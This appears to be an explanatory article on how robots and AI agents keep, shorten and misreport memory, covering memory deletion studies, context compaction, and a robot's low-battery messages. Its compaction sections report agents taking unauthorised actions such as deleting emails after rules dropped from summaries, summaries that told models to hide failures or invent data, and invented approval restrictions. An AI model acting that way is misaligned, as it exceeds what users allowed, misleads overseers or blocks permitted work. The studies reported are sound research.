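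Rasheed and Kabtoul point out that a robot that spends 20 minutes in a kitchen and 30 seconds looking into a bathroom gets a summary that mentions only the kitchen. A visitor who stays for a minute could be left out in the same way. With the default setting, the original description becomes eligible for deletion after an hour, possibly before the owner is home to ask about it.

A plain chronological record of observations preserved order better than eMEM did. On 13 questions about when an object had first appeared in a series of tours, the plain record scored 84.6 and eMEM 69.2. Thirteen questions are too few to be conclusive, but the result makes sense because a chronological record already lists events in order.

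eMEM also stores the robot's battery level and processor temperature, and it gives the language model a tool that fetches the latest readings. In the simulated houses these readings were artificial. None of the eight types of test asked about them, and the paper reports no answer that used them. Its results therefore provide no evidence on whether a robot with this memory would report its battery correctly.

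The tool would work for a report like "my battery is low", which needs only the latest reading. For "my battery was low at ten past two", the old reading would have to be saved as text or included in a summary. The paper gives the example of a steep ramp and rapid battery drain recorded at the same place, so a search near the ramp finds both. This could help a robot avoid the ramp, but it also makes it easier to wrongly conclude that the robot stopped because its battery was low.

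Search accuracy is a better reason to delete text than disk space. In a separate test, 100,000 entries took up only about 223 megabytes. With one entry per look, the household robot would need 35 eight-hour days to write that many in the full mode and almost three years in the saving mode. But eMEM's fast, approximate search found on average 89% of the ten closest matches with 1,000 entries stored and only 6% with 100,000. Random numbers were used in place of real descriptions, which probably made the task harder, and a slower setting raised the 6% to 21%.

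### Teaching a robot what to keep

A rule that deletes entries by age gives the owner's lost keys no priority over other objects. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann and colleagues let the user tell the robot what to keep. Their earlier memory tree kept everything. The new version builds the tree as events happen, gives every entry an expiry time, and turns the user's complaints into rules about what matters.

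An entry expires at

τ = t_end + Δt × γ

where t_end is the time the event ended and Δt is the default lifetime for that level of the tree, for example 15 minutes for raw observations and one day for a goal such as "drive to the kitchen". The factor γ is 1 up to the level of goals, then doubles with each level above, so the broadest summaries last longest.

When an entry expires, a language model receives it along with the rules and gives it a relevance score, α. The software then adds α × Δt to the expiry time and deletes the entry if the new time has also passed. The model can also keep an entry permanently. A summary never expires before the entries beneath it.

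With these settings, the household robot's picture of the chair, taken at 2:10, would expire at 2:25. If the software checked it at 2:30, a score of one would keep it until 2:40 and a score of zero would delete it. The entry for the goal would last until the next afternoon. An owner who asked in the evening could learn that the robot had been driving to the kitchen, but the picture of the chair would be gone unless the model had scored it high enough to last until then.

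Bärmann and colleagues tested the learning with pairs of questions. They asked about an event after its details had expired, told the system to always remember such things, and later asked about a similar event. They used simulated household chores, joined into histories of 5 or 25 episodes, and 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7. A language model graded the answers about the simulated chores, agreeing with human labels in 92% of a sample. People corrected the grades for ARMAR-7. The table gives the share of fully correct answers to the first and second questions.

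| Version | 5 simulated episodes | 25 simulated episodes | ARMAR-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes entries, learns what to keep | 20%, then 34% | 14%, then 20% | 12%, then 20% |
| Deletes by age alone | 18%, then 16% | 22%, then 16% | 10%, then 12% |
| Deletes nothing | 48%, then 28% | 26%, then 22% | 36%, then 22% |
| Deletes nothing, builds the tree only when asked | 58%, then 44% | 42%, then 22% | 32%, then 44% |

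The learning system improved in all three settings. The version that built its tree along the way and deleted nothing got worse, probably because the growing record gave it more chances to find the wrong event. On the short histories, learning had made up for the deletions by the second question, but on the long ones it had not clearly helped. A version that let the language model judge relevance without user feedback got 22% right on the second question, compared with 20% for the full system.

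Even after the user's instruction, the low-level details were already gone for 64% of the second questions on the short histories and 80% on the long ones. The system could still answer some of these questions from its summaries, which also followed the learned rules.

According to the paper's abstract, the system maintains accuracy while cutting memory size by 45% and the computation needed to answer by 35%. Those savings match the ones found on the short histories when the learning system is compared with the version that builds its tree only when someone asks a question. But that version got 51% of all questions fully right, and the learning system got 27%. Compared with the version that builds its tree along the way and deletes nothing, the learning system ended with a tree 60% smaller but used slightly more text to answer, and 43% more on ARMAR-7's recordings.

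This kind of deletion doesn't save energy overall either. A language model has to judge each expired entry, and Bärmann and colleagues acknowledge that their full system needs more total computation than the alternatives. They reduce the inconvenience by doing most of the deletion at night and running it on a server. A household robot could likewise delete entries while it charges, but it would make little sense to start doing so when the battery is low.

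On the long histories, the most accurate version kept every goal in a plain list and deleted nothing. It got 70% and then 72% fully right, but required 3.6 times as much reading as the learning system. The researchers expect the amount of reading to become unmanageable over a robot's lifetime. A plain list may still be the better choice for a single afternoon.

When the software deletes a journal entry, it leaves a marker with the period the entry covered, so the model that answers questions can distinguish a period with deleted entries from one in which nothing happened. The energy-saving mode could leave a similar marker to help explain a blank journal, such as a note that the robot looked at the door only every five minutes from one o'clock to five.

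The researchers also ran the system live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. New events took 47 seconds on average to reach the memory tree, and up to 7.2 minutes when a lot was happening, so a user could ask about recent events before they were in the tree. In one conversation, a user asked whether the robot had reached the fridge, and it said no. When the user asked why not, the robot replied that it had never tried. The user then asked both questions together, and the robot said that it had stopped before arriving and that the available history contained no reason. Each question had started a separate search of the memory, and nothing kept the answers consistent.

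## What an agent's notes lose and invent when its context is shortened

The household robot's notes can be shortened even when its battery is full, because an agent that works for hours produces more text than its context window holds. From time to time, it has to continue from a handoff summary instead of the full text. This process, called compaction, is like keeping a simplified journal, except that it saves tokens and computation instead of battery charge.

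After a compaction, an agent can still give a fluent account of its day, even if the summary contains errors. If a robot's owner said in the morning that the study was off limits, but the summary leaves this out, the robot may say in the evening that nobody gave it any restrictions. If the summary wrongly adds that the bedroom is off limits, the robot may report this as its owner's wish.

### When an agent compacts and what it keeps

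The harness starts a compaction when the history reaches a set fraction of the context window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as

ℓ(Hᵗ) ≥ α × Lₘₐₓ

Here ℓ(Hᵗ) is the length in tokens of the conversation up to turn t, Lₘₐₓ is the size of the window and α is the fraction. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α set to 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that harnesses usually start compaction when the window is 90 to 95% full. Developers have a reason to compact earlier, because models tend to reason less well as their input grows.

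Each summary builds on the last one. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe the step as

Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ, Rₜ)

The compressor C, usually the agent's own language model with a special prompt, writes the new summary Mₜ from the fixed instructions P, the previous summary Mₜ₋₁, the history since that summary, Hₜ, and the latest exchange, Rₜ. The agent then continues from P, Mₜ and Rₜ. Anything older than the previous compaction can reach the new summary only through Mₜ₋₁, so losses accumulate. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a detail and lost details are never recovered, a detail has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten compactions.

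Many agents also store the full history and could in principle summarise it afresh each time. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* that, at Claude Fable 5's prices, reading a history of 800,000 tokens would cost $8 and writing a summary of 100,000 tokens would cost $5. The writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Programming agents such as Codex and Claude Code therefore build on the previous summary. After a compaction, Codex displays a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

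The model has to write its summary before it knows the questions, like a robot choosing what to record. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a problem of one-way communication. One party sees the whole history and sends a message of limited length. A second party must then answer a question from the message alone. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so. Known mathematical limits on such messages therefore apply to summaries, however good the model is.

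In practice, a summary can do much worse than these limits. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it, with instructions that the summary would only be used to check whether a given item was in the set. Answers from the summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such checks, made far fewer errors in the same amount of space. Few agents need to remember a list this long, so the test is a poor guide to ordinary summaries, but it shows that a model may lose information even when its instructions specify the kind of question the summary must answer.

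### Rules that disappear from the summary

Salle and colleagues studied compaction in tasks that take an agent hours. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the same harness, OpenCode. The tasks came from three benchmarks: reproducing machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuilding software (ProgramBench) and training small language models (PostTrainBench).

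In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The first message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original program or its source code, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation instead of wrapping the original. The harness does not repeat this message after a compaction, so the agent has the rules only if its summary restates them. The summary prompt includes an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

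| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The two GPT models generally compacted more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so the averages for later summaries probably come mostly from them. This change in the mix of models may explain part of the rise. Gemini is not in the table because it rarely filled its context and broke the rules in most of its ProgramBench runs.

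Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each summary restated the rules. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model counted a rule as kept and the researcher did not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

Salle and colleagues took 44 real programming sessions from the SWE-chat collection and extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge. The summaries dropped only 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change.

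The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to carry on. A household robot needs to know that the kitchen is still dirty to decide what to do next, but it can clean the kitchen without knowing that its owner asked it not to vacuum before eight.

### Why the scores hardly change

An agent can lose most of its rules and still score as well as before. Salle and colleagues set compaction to start at different context lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest, yet its scores were similar. Claude Opus 4.6's scores didn't suffer either. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at the lowest setting, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Results on PostTrainBench varied too much to tell whether the setting mattered.

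They also compared five ways of compacting. In the default, the agent's own model summarises its work. The other four each changed one thing:

- The harness cleared old outputs from tools.
- It saved a full copy of the context to a file.
- It removed the model's earlier reasoning before the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summary.

None of these did reliably better than the default. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, and summaries by the smaller model had the same effect. Neither change clearly hurt Claude Opus 4.6. With only two runs per task and setting, the comparison could have missed small differences.

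The full copy did not help either, although it made every detail recoverable in principle. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it, falling from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent benefits from such a file only if it looks things up in it, and the agent may have no sign that anything is missing.

The scores hold up because these benchmarks set a fixed goal at the start and the agent's progress is in files. After a compaction, the agent can open the files to see how far it got. The rule against using the internet was only in the first message, so the agent can't recover it from the files. The ProgramBench score also doesn't depend on whether the agent still had the rules, because it is the share of tests that the finished program passes.

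Compaction can ruin an agent's results when the agent cannot go back to the original text. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which an agent that compacted its context scored 70.5 on a set of research questions but only 0.1 on a task whose answers depended on almost every line of the input.

A household robot's account of its afternoon is reliable only for events that left evidence it can still observe. The robot can infer from a tidy living room that it has been there, but it can't work out what its owner said at noon by looking at the room.

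### Estimates of how much survives

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses than the 19% in SWE-chat. They wrote 15 constraints on how an assistant should act or answer, and inserted each into long records of chats, tool use and online research. On average, compaction removed 83% of the constraints.

A difference in what the two studies counted explains only a small part of the gap. Wang and colleagues counted only conditions on how to do the task, whereas more than a third of the constraints from SWE-chat described what to build. Without those descriptions, the SWE-chat summaries still kept about 74% of the constraints.

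The records differed more. To reach 100,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues joined chats on similar topics, an average of 128 per record, and in the main test they put the constraint in the first message. A model could reasonably treat a remark from the first of 128 conversations as out of date. Retention was lowest in these chats and reached about 90% in records of tool use only 10,000 tokens long. It was generally higher when the constraint came near the end. Calling the constraint important or saying that it applied to the whole session also helped, but doing both added little.

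Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, together with the records of the agents that had worked on those problems. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints, so the use of artificial records can't fully explain the losses.

The choice of model matters at least as much. Most of the summaries in this study came from fairly small open-weight models. Two of the methods only deleted text instead of writing a summary, and they kept almost none of the inserted constraints. GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, kept between 6.7% and 98% of them, depending on the kind of record. The SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code, which normally runs on Anthropic's commercial models.

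In ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%, with the same harness and prompt. Codex also compacted more often, which gave it more chances to lose a rule. The gap between two models in this one study is about as wide as the gap between the two studies, so neither 17% nor 81% is a general survival rate that an owner could apply to a particular robot.

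The studies do agree that instructions on how to work are poorly preserved. Wang and colleagues sorted their constraints into five types, and every method that wrote summaries kept fewer process constraints than any other type.

### When a lost rule changes what the agent does

ProgramBench provides no evidence that losing a rule from its notes leads an agent to break it, because the agents that broke the rules had started before their first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule could instead lead an agent to leave it out of its notes, since an agent already copying the original program has little reason to restate the rule against copying.

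Experiments that test a single rule give a clearer answer. Wang and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to continue, without giving permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the constraint (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost it (37%).

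When the researchers repeated the constraint right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One possible reason is that some summaries had also changed the task. In the paper's example, the request for suggestions had become a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of attempts, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Most of the increase came from arbitrary company rules. Violations rose much less for rules that matched the models' training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because the models often refused such requests anyway.

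The violations depended on whether the rule was in the summary. Chen had three language models judge whether each of 81 compacted contexts still contained the rule, and took the majority verdict. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 contexts that still contained it, but broke it 40% of the time in the 63 that had lost it. For GLM-5.1, violations rose to 60% when Chen removed the rule from the summary by hand and fell to 0% when Chen put it back.

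How often an agent breaks a rule also depends on which model writes its summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the company rules in 7% of attempts when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Testing an agent without the model that writes its summaries would therefore miss part of the risk.

As Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main test also used tight limits, and its sessions were far shorter than a day's work, so the 30% is not a forecast for ordinary use. But the trend is directly relevant to a robot that writes shorter notes to save power, because its owner might expect those notes to omit details of the afternoon but not that morning's instructions.

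Developers can avoid much of this loss by keeping rules separate from the summary. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the harness preserved. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any constraints into a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list retained over 90% of the constraints. On questions with two options, where guessing would score 50%, a model chose the answer that respected the constraint about 54% of the time without the list and 93 to 96% of the time with it.

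### Plans that the agent takes for facts

A summary can also contain things that never happened or that nobody said. One reason is that most compaction prompts call for more than a record of what happened. Of 29 prompts that Min and Chen collected from widely used agent systems, 21 call for decisions or next steps, and the model works some of these out as it writes. Once the original text is gone, the agent can't distinguish these conclusions from things it observed.

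Min and Chen analysed 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while it worked with simulated apps. Their compaction prompt came from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and divided each summary into sections. A second model checked whether each entry contained information from the apps' output or from the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Entries with no source |
|---|---|---|
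| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

An entry without a source can still be true. A sensible plan for the next step has no source in the apps' output. The user's original request did not count as a source either, so even an accurate restatement of it could count as unsupported. This probably explains much of the 86.1%. The checking model also tended to miss sources, so Min and Chen treat all these shares as upper bounds.

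Some entries did cause errors. In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed sending the movie list as the next step, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend had not asked for. If the user had asked why, the agent could have cited the summary.

Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was following a particular entry in its summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any output, three contradicted the output, and four were supported. Successful runs presumably follow summary entries too, so this count can't be used to estimate how often a bad entry leads to failure.

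Their second experiment is better evidence. When they deleted, at every compaction, the entries that had no source, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Deleting them only once would not have been enough, because the model wrote new unsupported decisions and to-dos each time. Only about a fifth of the old ones reappeared in the next summary, but every summary still contained about four.

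### Invented permissions and restrictions

Chu (2026) reports in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* that OpenAI found instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of the handoff summaries one of its models wrote during training, and in 0.27% of those another model wrote. Chu studies a less dramatic error, in which a summary misstates what the agent is allowed to do.

To measure this, Chu gave each simulated office task a permission ledger, a table kept outside the model's context that lists actions as allowed, forbidden or requiring approval from a named person. An event log records approvals and refusals as they happen. A restriction in a summary counts as unsupported if the ledger lists the action as allowed and the restriction appears in neither the rules nor the user's request.

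Two AI readers compared the summaries with these records. On new tasks, they confirmed unsupported restrictions in 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b, both small open models. They confirmed false permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The readers saw only summaries that a simpler program had flagged, so they will have missed some cases. Because they were copies of the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right. Chu checked 60 items by hand and agreed with the AI labels on 78% of them.

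Chu tested whether an unsupported restriction changes the behavior of the successor, the model instance that continues from the summary. Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction, then ran the successor four times with the original summary and four times with harmless filler in place of the restriction. If the restriction made the successor more cautious, the successor should ask for approval less often with the filler.

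| Test | Summaries | Runs that asked, original | Runs that asked, filler | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used to develop the method | 64 | 98% | 59% | < 0.001 |
| Main test on new tasks | 37 | 85% | 80% | 0.58 |
| First follow-up | 39 | 78% | 68% | 0.027 |
| Second follow-up | 34 | 87% | 79% | 0.11 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this consistent across summaries if the filler had no effect. Chu fixed the plan for the main test before running it, and the test showed no clear effect. The rate of asking fell for eight summaries and rose for five, which could easily happen by chance.

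The first follow-up reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but the result is fragile. It came mostly from Qwen3-8B, and leaving out either of two groups of that model's tasks raises p to 0.096. Chu planned this follow-up only after the main test failed and does not count it as a replication.

The effect was probably weak because of how these restrictions arose. In one case, the system rejected the agent's request to publish to "release notes for version 4.2" because the name was wrong. The summary then stated that the agent needed explicit approval to publish the release notes, although it was free to publish them under the correct name, "release-notes". Removing that sentence still left the successor without the right name, so it asked anyway. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summaries in the main test, the share of runs in which the agent asked fell from 85% to 29%.

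A household robot could make the same mistake at a locked door. It fails to get into the study, notes that it needs permission to go in, and tells its owner so in the evening, even though the owner never set such a rule.

False permissions seem to matter more, although the evidence is limited. In the clearest cases, someone had approved an action and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary left out the withdrawal. Replacing the false permission with filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 of 120 runs to 7. There were none when the agent had the full history instead of a summary. But Chu combined these runs only after seeing the results, and all the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four types of task. In a later set, the number fell only from 17 of 48 runs to 11.

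Many of the invented restrictions began before the model wrote its summary. In 46 of the 64 cases from the tasks used to develop the method, the agent had already linked the action to approval in its reasoning, often as a guess. The system prompt contained the sentence "Some actions need approval" without specifying which. Chu replaced it with a sentence stating that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it.

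On new tasks, the change cut the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction from 1.8% to 0.3%. The agents asked for approvals that the ledger required about as often as before, in 2,199 of 3,840 runs compared with 2,205. The program that flagged summaries may have missed restrictions that the agents worded differently under the new prompt, so the real drop in unsupported restrictions could be smaller.

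The new sentence was also true in all of these tasks, because the rules or the request named every approval the agent needed. Few owners write down everything a robot should ask about first, so in most homes the same sentence could stop the robot from asking when it should.

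## Whether an agent can tell its operating mode and that its memory was shortened

The household robot's language model has information about the battery charge or the camera's schedule only if a program has put it into the context window. But when the robot says "I keep a simplified journal when I am saving energy", its owner will assume that it can tell when it is saving energy. If the energy-saving mode passes the owner's questions to a smaller model, that model can't compare the two modes, because it never runs in the full mode.

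Software can give the model its operating mode directly, for example in a status line above each question. The model may also be able to infer the mode if it receives the log with its timestamps, since entries five minutes apart suggest that the camera is taking fewer pictures. But a faulty camera could produce the same gaps, and the model can't see them once a summary replaces the entries.

A model has to learn from its context what kind of body it controls. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which language models controlled a small wheeled robot at the company Andon Labs. A model sent the robot down stairs, and it began to avoid stairs once the researchers told it that it was a wheeled robot. The robot still went over an edge when it drove closer to photograph some stairs as a warning.

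Compaction by summary leaves a clearer trace, because the handoff summary is in the context afterwards. An agent could recognise the summary and infer that compaction had occurred. In one demonstration, an agent described its summary correctly but got this inference wrong.

### An agent that denied its compaction

Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, built a compaction system in an experimental language for connecting agents. A second program starts each compaction when the agent's token count crosses a threshold. The agent acknowledges each of the program's control messages but has no information about the program or the compaction. For the test, Waites set the threshold to zero so that a single message triggered a compaction. The log showed that the summariser received 3,404 tokens and returned 541.

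Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent correctly explained what compaction is and said it had not happened yet. When asked whether its window contained a context summary, the agent said yes and described it accurately. Waites asked how the summary had got there without compaction. The agent answered that the system had provided it at the start of the conversation as a "briefing or recap". When Waites pressed it, the agent insisted that the summary was not evidence of compaction.

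The agent was right that the system had supplied the summary, but wrong about when and why. Its explanation was plausible because a harness could well open a conversation with background notes, and in both cases the model receives a text that begins with a summary. Waites argues that to notice the change, the agent would need to remember first having no summary and then having one, and compaction erases the first memory. That explains why the agent could not remember the compaction, but it could still have inferred it, since it knew what compaction was and had a labelled summary in its context.

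Waites then added one line to the agent's context, giving the number of compactions so far. With the same model and prompts, the agent now answered that there had been one compaction cycle in the session and cited the added line as its source. Waites suggests supplying the current time and how full the context window is in the same way. Without a clock, an agent can't tell whether its user replied after two seconds or two hours.

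This was a single informal demonstration, and Waites does not report how often the agent would give each answer if asked repeatedly. The wording "Have you experienced compaction?" may also have made a denial more likely, and Waites concedes that the agent was right in one sense, because compaction happens between turns and nobody experiences it. There seems to be no controlled study yet. Such a study would compact some conversations but not others, ask the same question in all of them, and sometimes give the agent a false count of compactions. If agents then reported compactions that had never happened, their answers would depend on the added line and not on any other sign of compaction.

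*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length, and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered eight correctly, said it no longer had the information for the other twelve, and invented nothing. With only twelve missing facts tested, the true rate of invention could still be as high as about 22%.

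The result also gives little evidence about whether Claude could tell that its memory had been shortened. A model that had never received the twelve facts could have declined to answer in the same way. Each question also named the fact it was about, which made the gap easy to find. When an owner asks the household robot "How was your afternoon?", the question doesn't identify any missing fact.

### Thinking of a number

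A similar problem arises when a model makes a choice without writing it down. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a reply confirming that the model had thought of one, they asked a single question, such as whether the number was 4. They asked each model about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate conversations.

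Suppose a model really does pick a number before the question comes and then answers honestly. It will say yes to 4 exactly as often as it picks 4, so the ten rates must add up to one:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

A model that always picks 7 would answer yes to 7 every time and never to any other number. If it picked evenly, it would answer yes to each of the ten numbers 10% of the time, so the rates of yes answers add up to one in both cases.

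For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less. These models answered "no" for nearly every number, although one of the ten had to be right if they had picked any. "No" is a good guess for each question on its own, since each number has only a one in ten chance of being right. A model that had picked a number could also produce a low total by lying about it, but nothing in the set-up gave it a reason to lie.

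But a total near one does not show that a model held a number. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. When the researchers removed most of the randomness from its choice of tokens, the total for ten numbers was 0.985, almost all of it from saying yes to 7. A model would give the same answers whether it had chosen 7 and kept it or computed afresh each time that 7 was the most likely answer.

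Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, for example by weight. The model contradicted itself in 86.5% of the games, which the researchers take as evidence that it had not settled on an object. But when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Many of the contradictions must therefore have had another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

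Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't read it. This did not reliably help in the number test, where DeepSeek-R1 came to 0.64, o3-mini to 0.205 and QwQ-32B to 0.005. It helped a great deal in a test modelled on a magic trick, in which the model thinks of four numbers, follows instructions to copy, move and remove them, and then names two numbers that should be identical. The best model without written reasoning succeeded in 26% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 100% and o3-mini in 96.7%.

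Huang and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning text, which the model uses as a scratchpad. The model gives both numbers in its last reply, so it can make up four numbers at that point and work through all the instructions in writing, without having held anything since the start.

### Keeping the secret word

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested what happens when a model's reasoning stays in the context. Chat interfaces normally discard the reasoning between turns, along with any word the model has picked. In their version of Hangman, the model chooses a secret word and a program guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. They asked the model to reveal its word in one branch, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A model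 passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed, denied the rest and had not given the word away earlier. The table shows how often each model passed in 50 games.

| What the model received besides the conversation | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Entries from Mem0, a memory store | 2% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
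| A private note, rewritten when the model chose to | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| A private note, with an update step every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Mem0 didn't help because it saved details from the conversation, such as the user's wish to guess the letter "h", and the conversation didn't contain the secret word. The private note usually used fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning used. Without the note or the full reasoning, gpt-oss-120b often confirmed several words in the same game, whereas gpt-oss-20b tended to deny all of them, including the one it had revealed.

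The note was less reliable in a second game, in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness. With an update step every turn, gpt-oss-120b passed 96% of the time but Qwen3-32B only 18%. Qwen3-32B often revealed the illness during the game.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model with only the public conversation can't play properly. Suppose that "galaxy" and "jungle" both fit the conversation so far, and the player asks whether there is an A. The right answer depends on which word the model picked, but the model receives the same text in both cases, so its probability of answering yes is the same whichever word it picked. The proof assumes that the choice could have gone either way, so it doesn't apply to a model that always arrives at the same word from the same text, much as GPT-4o nearly always arrived at 7.

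In November 2025 the researchers tried Hangman in the ordinary interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one game, a summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that the model had chosen "galaxy". On the next turn it reasoned from "jungle" instead and told the player that the word had no A.

All three models played on as though they had a word, and admitted they had none only when the researchers asked whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation. The question also asked them to "please admit" that they didn't have the word if they couldn't find it. A model could make the admission just by going along with this request, so it is weak evidence that the model could tell it had no word.

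The household robot has the same problem with its own decisions. Its model might decide at noon to keep the journal short, and the harness might then discard the reasoning. Unless the decision is in a note or other text, the robot's explanation in the evening is probably a new guess at why the entries are short. (Whether a model can recall an earlier intention from its activations is a separate question.)

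### What a robot wrote with a low battery

In *Butter-Bench*, the language model controlling the robot could call a status tool for battery readings. During early development, the battery was running out and the charging dock malfunctioned while Claude Sonnet 3.5, then in control, was repeatedly told to dock. After its second failed attempt, the model reported plainly that the battery was at 19%, with 14.11 volts and a current of −0.91 amperes, that it was not charging, and that the docking command had timed out. It recommended that someone check for obstacles and make sure the dock had power.

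By the twenty-first attempt, the model was outputting the same figures but had labelled each one "memory_corruption". The output also included a claim that the system had become conscious and chosen chaos, and a quotation from the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two attempts later, the labels were "emotional_baggage", "repressed_memories" and "childhood_trauma", and by the twenty-fifth attempt the model had generated a musical about docking.

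The battery can't explain the change in tone, because its readings stayed the same while the text went from sober to theatrical. The repeated instruction and the model's own earlier replies are more likely causes. Those replies were presumably still in its context, where each joke made another more likely. Fiction also offers many examples of how malfunctioning computers talk. Nothing in the status readings corresponded to corrupted memory or trauma.

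Even the battery figures need checking, because a negative current normally means that a battery is discharging, and the charge and voltage should have fallen over more than twenty attempts. The attempts may have been too close together for the readings to change, the gauge may have been stuck, or the model may have copied old figures from its context. These explanations could be distinguished with a log of the status readings.

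Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to charge, but wrote nothing like the musical. Since two models can write so differently about the same kind of trouble, the style of a message is a poor guide to how serious the trouble is. An owner who receives a calm message from one robot and a desperate one from another would learn more by comparing the battery readings. Something inside Claude Sonnet 3.5 may have changed as the failures accumulated, but the tone of its text can't establish that.

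The incident gave the researchers an idea for a test. They let the robot's battery run low, led the model to believe that its charger was broken, and offered a repair if it would do things it shouldn't, such as share a picture of a confidential document. A model in this position could falsely report a broken charger without intending to deceive.

### "My battery is low and it's getting dark"

A journalist wrote the most famous low-battery message attributed to a robot. On 12 February 2019, NASA was about to make its final attempt to contact the Mars rover Opportunity, which had been silent since the dust storm of June 2018. Jacob Margolis, a science reporter in Los Angeles, wrote on Twitter that the last message from the rover "was basically" that its battery was low and it was getting dark.

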